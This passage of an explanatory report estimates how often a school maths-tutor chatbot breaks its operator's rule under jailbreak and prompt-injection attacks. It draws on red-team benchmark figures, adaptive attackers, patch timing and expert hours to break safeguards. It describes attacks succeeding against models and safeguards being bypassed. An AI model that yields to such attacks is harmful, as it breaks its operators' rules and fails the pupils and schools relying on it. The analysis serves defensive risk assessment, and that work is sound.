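Keeping the rule hidden probably helps less. In the MELON experiment described earlier, attacks usually succeeded even when the attacker didn't know how the defence was designed. A pupil can also guess the gist of the tutor's rule after one refusal.

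### How quickly the operator fixes a weakness

The 5,000 copied attempts in the example would take 25 days at 200 a day. Each day that the schools delay blocking the attack adds 100 sessions in which the chatbot breaks the rule. If they blocked it completely after a week, copied attempts would lead to 700 such sessions instead of 2,500, and the total would fall from 2,934 to 1,134. Of the changes in the earlier table, only a large drop in the number or success rate of copied attempts would prevent more rule-breaking.

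A patch can work very well against the attack it targets. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). If copied attempts succeeded 1% of the time after a patch, only 36 more would succeed in the remaining 18 days.

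But people may reword the attack. If rewording restored the success rate to 30%, roughly as it did for the GPT-3.5 jailbreaks that OpenAI blocked in 2023, copied attempts would break the tutor's rule another 1,080 times after the patch, for a total of 1,780 over the 25 days. The schools should test a patch on reworded attacks before assuming it has ended the copying. They also need a way to hear about new attacks, since the delay includes the time before anyone notices them.

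### Why the risk can rise after launch

If the chatbot stays the same, the chance that somebody has found a working attack rises as more people try. Under the earlier assumption that one person in 10,000 can find one, that chance is 18% after 2,000 persistent users and 63% after 10,000. A tutor with no failures in its first term may therefore still fail in its third year.

Attackers also improve. On the same coding scenarios, the newer version of Shade raised the attack success rate from 9.26% to 56.87% on Fable 5.1, and from 2.68% to 90.93% on Claude Opus 5 with reasoning turned on. Opus 5 looked more secure than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less secure against the newer one, so a comparison between two models may not last if it depends on one adaptive attacker. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates general-purpose jailbreaks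 against the best-defended systems.

Changing the model can raise or lower the risk. The newer Shade's success rate was lower against Fable 5.1 (56.87%) than against Fable 5 (86.87%), but an operator who switched from Claude Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 would have seen it rise from 19.47% to 56.87%. These rates are for models with reasoning turned on and without the probes.

Part of the difference arose because a cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through a reply from Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would resist the attacks that the classifier diverted, which may have been the most dangerous ones. With this kind of routing, the model an operator selects may not be the one that answers the user.

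### What the published scores allow a reader to infer

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content. TechRepublic describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6.

If these are rates per attempt, the direct failure rate of 0.01% would give an attacker at most about a 10% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, and the indirect rate of 2.87% would give at most about 35% within 15. The direct score is more relevant to the maths tutor, but it can replace the 1% in the estimate only if the attacks resemble what pupils type. If the attacks are much harder, the tutor will break its rules even less often with ordinary pupils.

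OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreak tests, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection. This is useful because a model can resist a fixed prompt and still break a rule later in a conversation. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress on those requests, but the remaining 8.5% is not an estimate of how many of a chatbot's conversations will break a rule.

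Anthropic's card reports several kinds of test, including Gray Swan's benchmark of planted instructions, which covers 37 scenarios. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks from its contests that worked on several models, then tried them on newer models that contestants had not attacked. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
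|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among the other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard blocking classifiers but without protections specific to prompt injection, while the other models may have had additional safeguards.

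This benchmark comes closest to measuring how often copied attacks work after a change of model. If the schools moved to a new model and copied prompts then worked 0.1% of the time, the tutor would break the rule about five times in 5,000 attempts instead of 2,500 times. The benchmark uses planted instructions, so the figure for the tutor could be quite different. The benefit would also last only until pupils found an attack on the new model.

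In its browser test, Anthropic took attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and used them on later models. Fable 5.1 failed in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. With no failures in 110 scenarios, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.7%, and it could be higher if attackers adapted to those safeguards.

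Both companies have released newer models since these tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. An operator that upgrades will need new rates, because the model and the safeguards around it may have changed.

### Counting an expert's hours

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how much effort its experts need to break a model's safeguards. For certain kinds of harmful request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. The institute broke the safeguards of every system it tested.

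When one break is enough to cause serious harm, time to a break is easier to interpret than an attack success rate. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, an increase from about 10 minutes to seven hours raises the cost of an attack from about $17 to $700, which an operator can compare with what a secret is worth to an attacker. This is only the cost of the first break, and a general-purpose jailbreak that took seven hours to find might take seconds to copy.

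The time an attack takes also depends heavily on what the attacker wants. The summary of Davies's talk gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the improvement to companies' work on a subset of misuse requests, and says this is why a model can look robust in its system card and then produce toxic replies that people quickly post online. Developers probably don't apply their strongest protections to a tutor's ban on final answers, so the tutor's operator should not rely on the longest times. These results are also a year old.

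Expert hours are hard to convert into pupil hours. Two thousand pupils who each try for half an hour spend 1,000 hours in total, more than 140 times the seven hours the experts needed. Pupils are less skilled and will repeat one another's ideas, but some may know more about jailbreaks than their teachers expect. A test that recorded how long ordinary users took to break one operator's rule would be more useful than either the expert figure or the number of messages alone.

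### Do only worst-case tests count?

There is a good argument for ignoring fixed-test scores altogether. Most of the broken sessions in the example come from copied attacks, which exist only because somebody found a way past the rule. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". In its results for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's fixed attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while the newer Shade broke 38 of 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts. The scenarios and the number of attempts differ, but an operator who saw only the 0.3% figure would not have expected Shade to succeed so often.

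Worst-case tests can instead overestimate rule-breaking. Shade trains on the same scenarios that Gray Swan uses to test it. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first point is weaker for a product that anyone can buy and practise on. Most pupils never attack the tutor. If the schools applied the paid workers' 11.7% to the 20,000 ordinary conflicts, they would expect 2,340 broken sessions instead of 200.

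Applying the fixed-test rate to everyone is an equally serious mistake. At 1%, the 20,000 conflicts, 2,000 persistent users and 5,000 copied attempts would produce 270 broken sessions, less than a tenth of the 2,934 in the full estimate.

The worst-case result should therefore determine whether the model gets access to a secret or a powerful tool. It should not be used to predict rule-breaking in ordinary use, for which a fixed test with realistic requests remains the best basis. Once a worst-case test shows that at least one attacker is likely to succeed, patching faster may protect more sessions than modestly improving the model's resistance.

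### What a usable report would disclose

For an operator to make this calculation, a laboratory would have to publish more than one average:

- the number of attempts allowed at each rule, how long attackers had, and whether they could start new conversations
- what attackers saw after each attempt, what they knew about the defence, and whether they had practised on the test scenarios
- how many people attacked, how experienced they were, and what they earned for a success
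- the results for each rule, including how many people broke it
- the success rate after each number of attempts
- how often a successful attack worked again when someone else used it, both before and after a patch
- the exact model, settings and safeguards, with the share of replies that came from a fallback model and the share of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked.

The settings need more care than they usually get. Gray Swan discovered that some runs in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labelled "without thinking" although the models had used their reasoning mode. A change in the default behaviour of Anthropic's interface caused the error.

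Anthropic's coding results also show why an operator needs to know how the share of scenarios broken grows with the number of attempts. For Fable 5.1 without probes, the card gives the older Shade's success rate per attempt (9.26%) and the number of scenarios it broke within 200 attempts (31 of 40). An operator who limits users to 20 attempts needs the share broken within 20, which depends on how the successes were distributed. That share would be about 17% if most of the successes came from a few very weak scenarios, and about 72% if they were spread evenly over the 31 scenarios.
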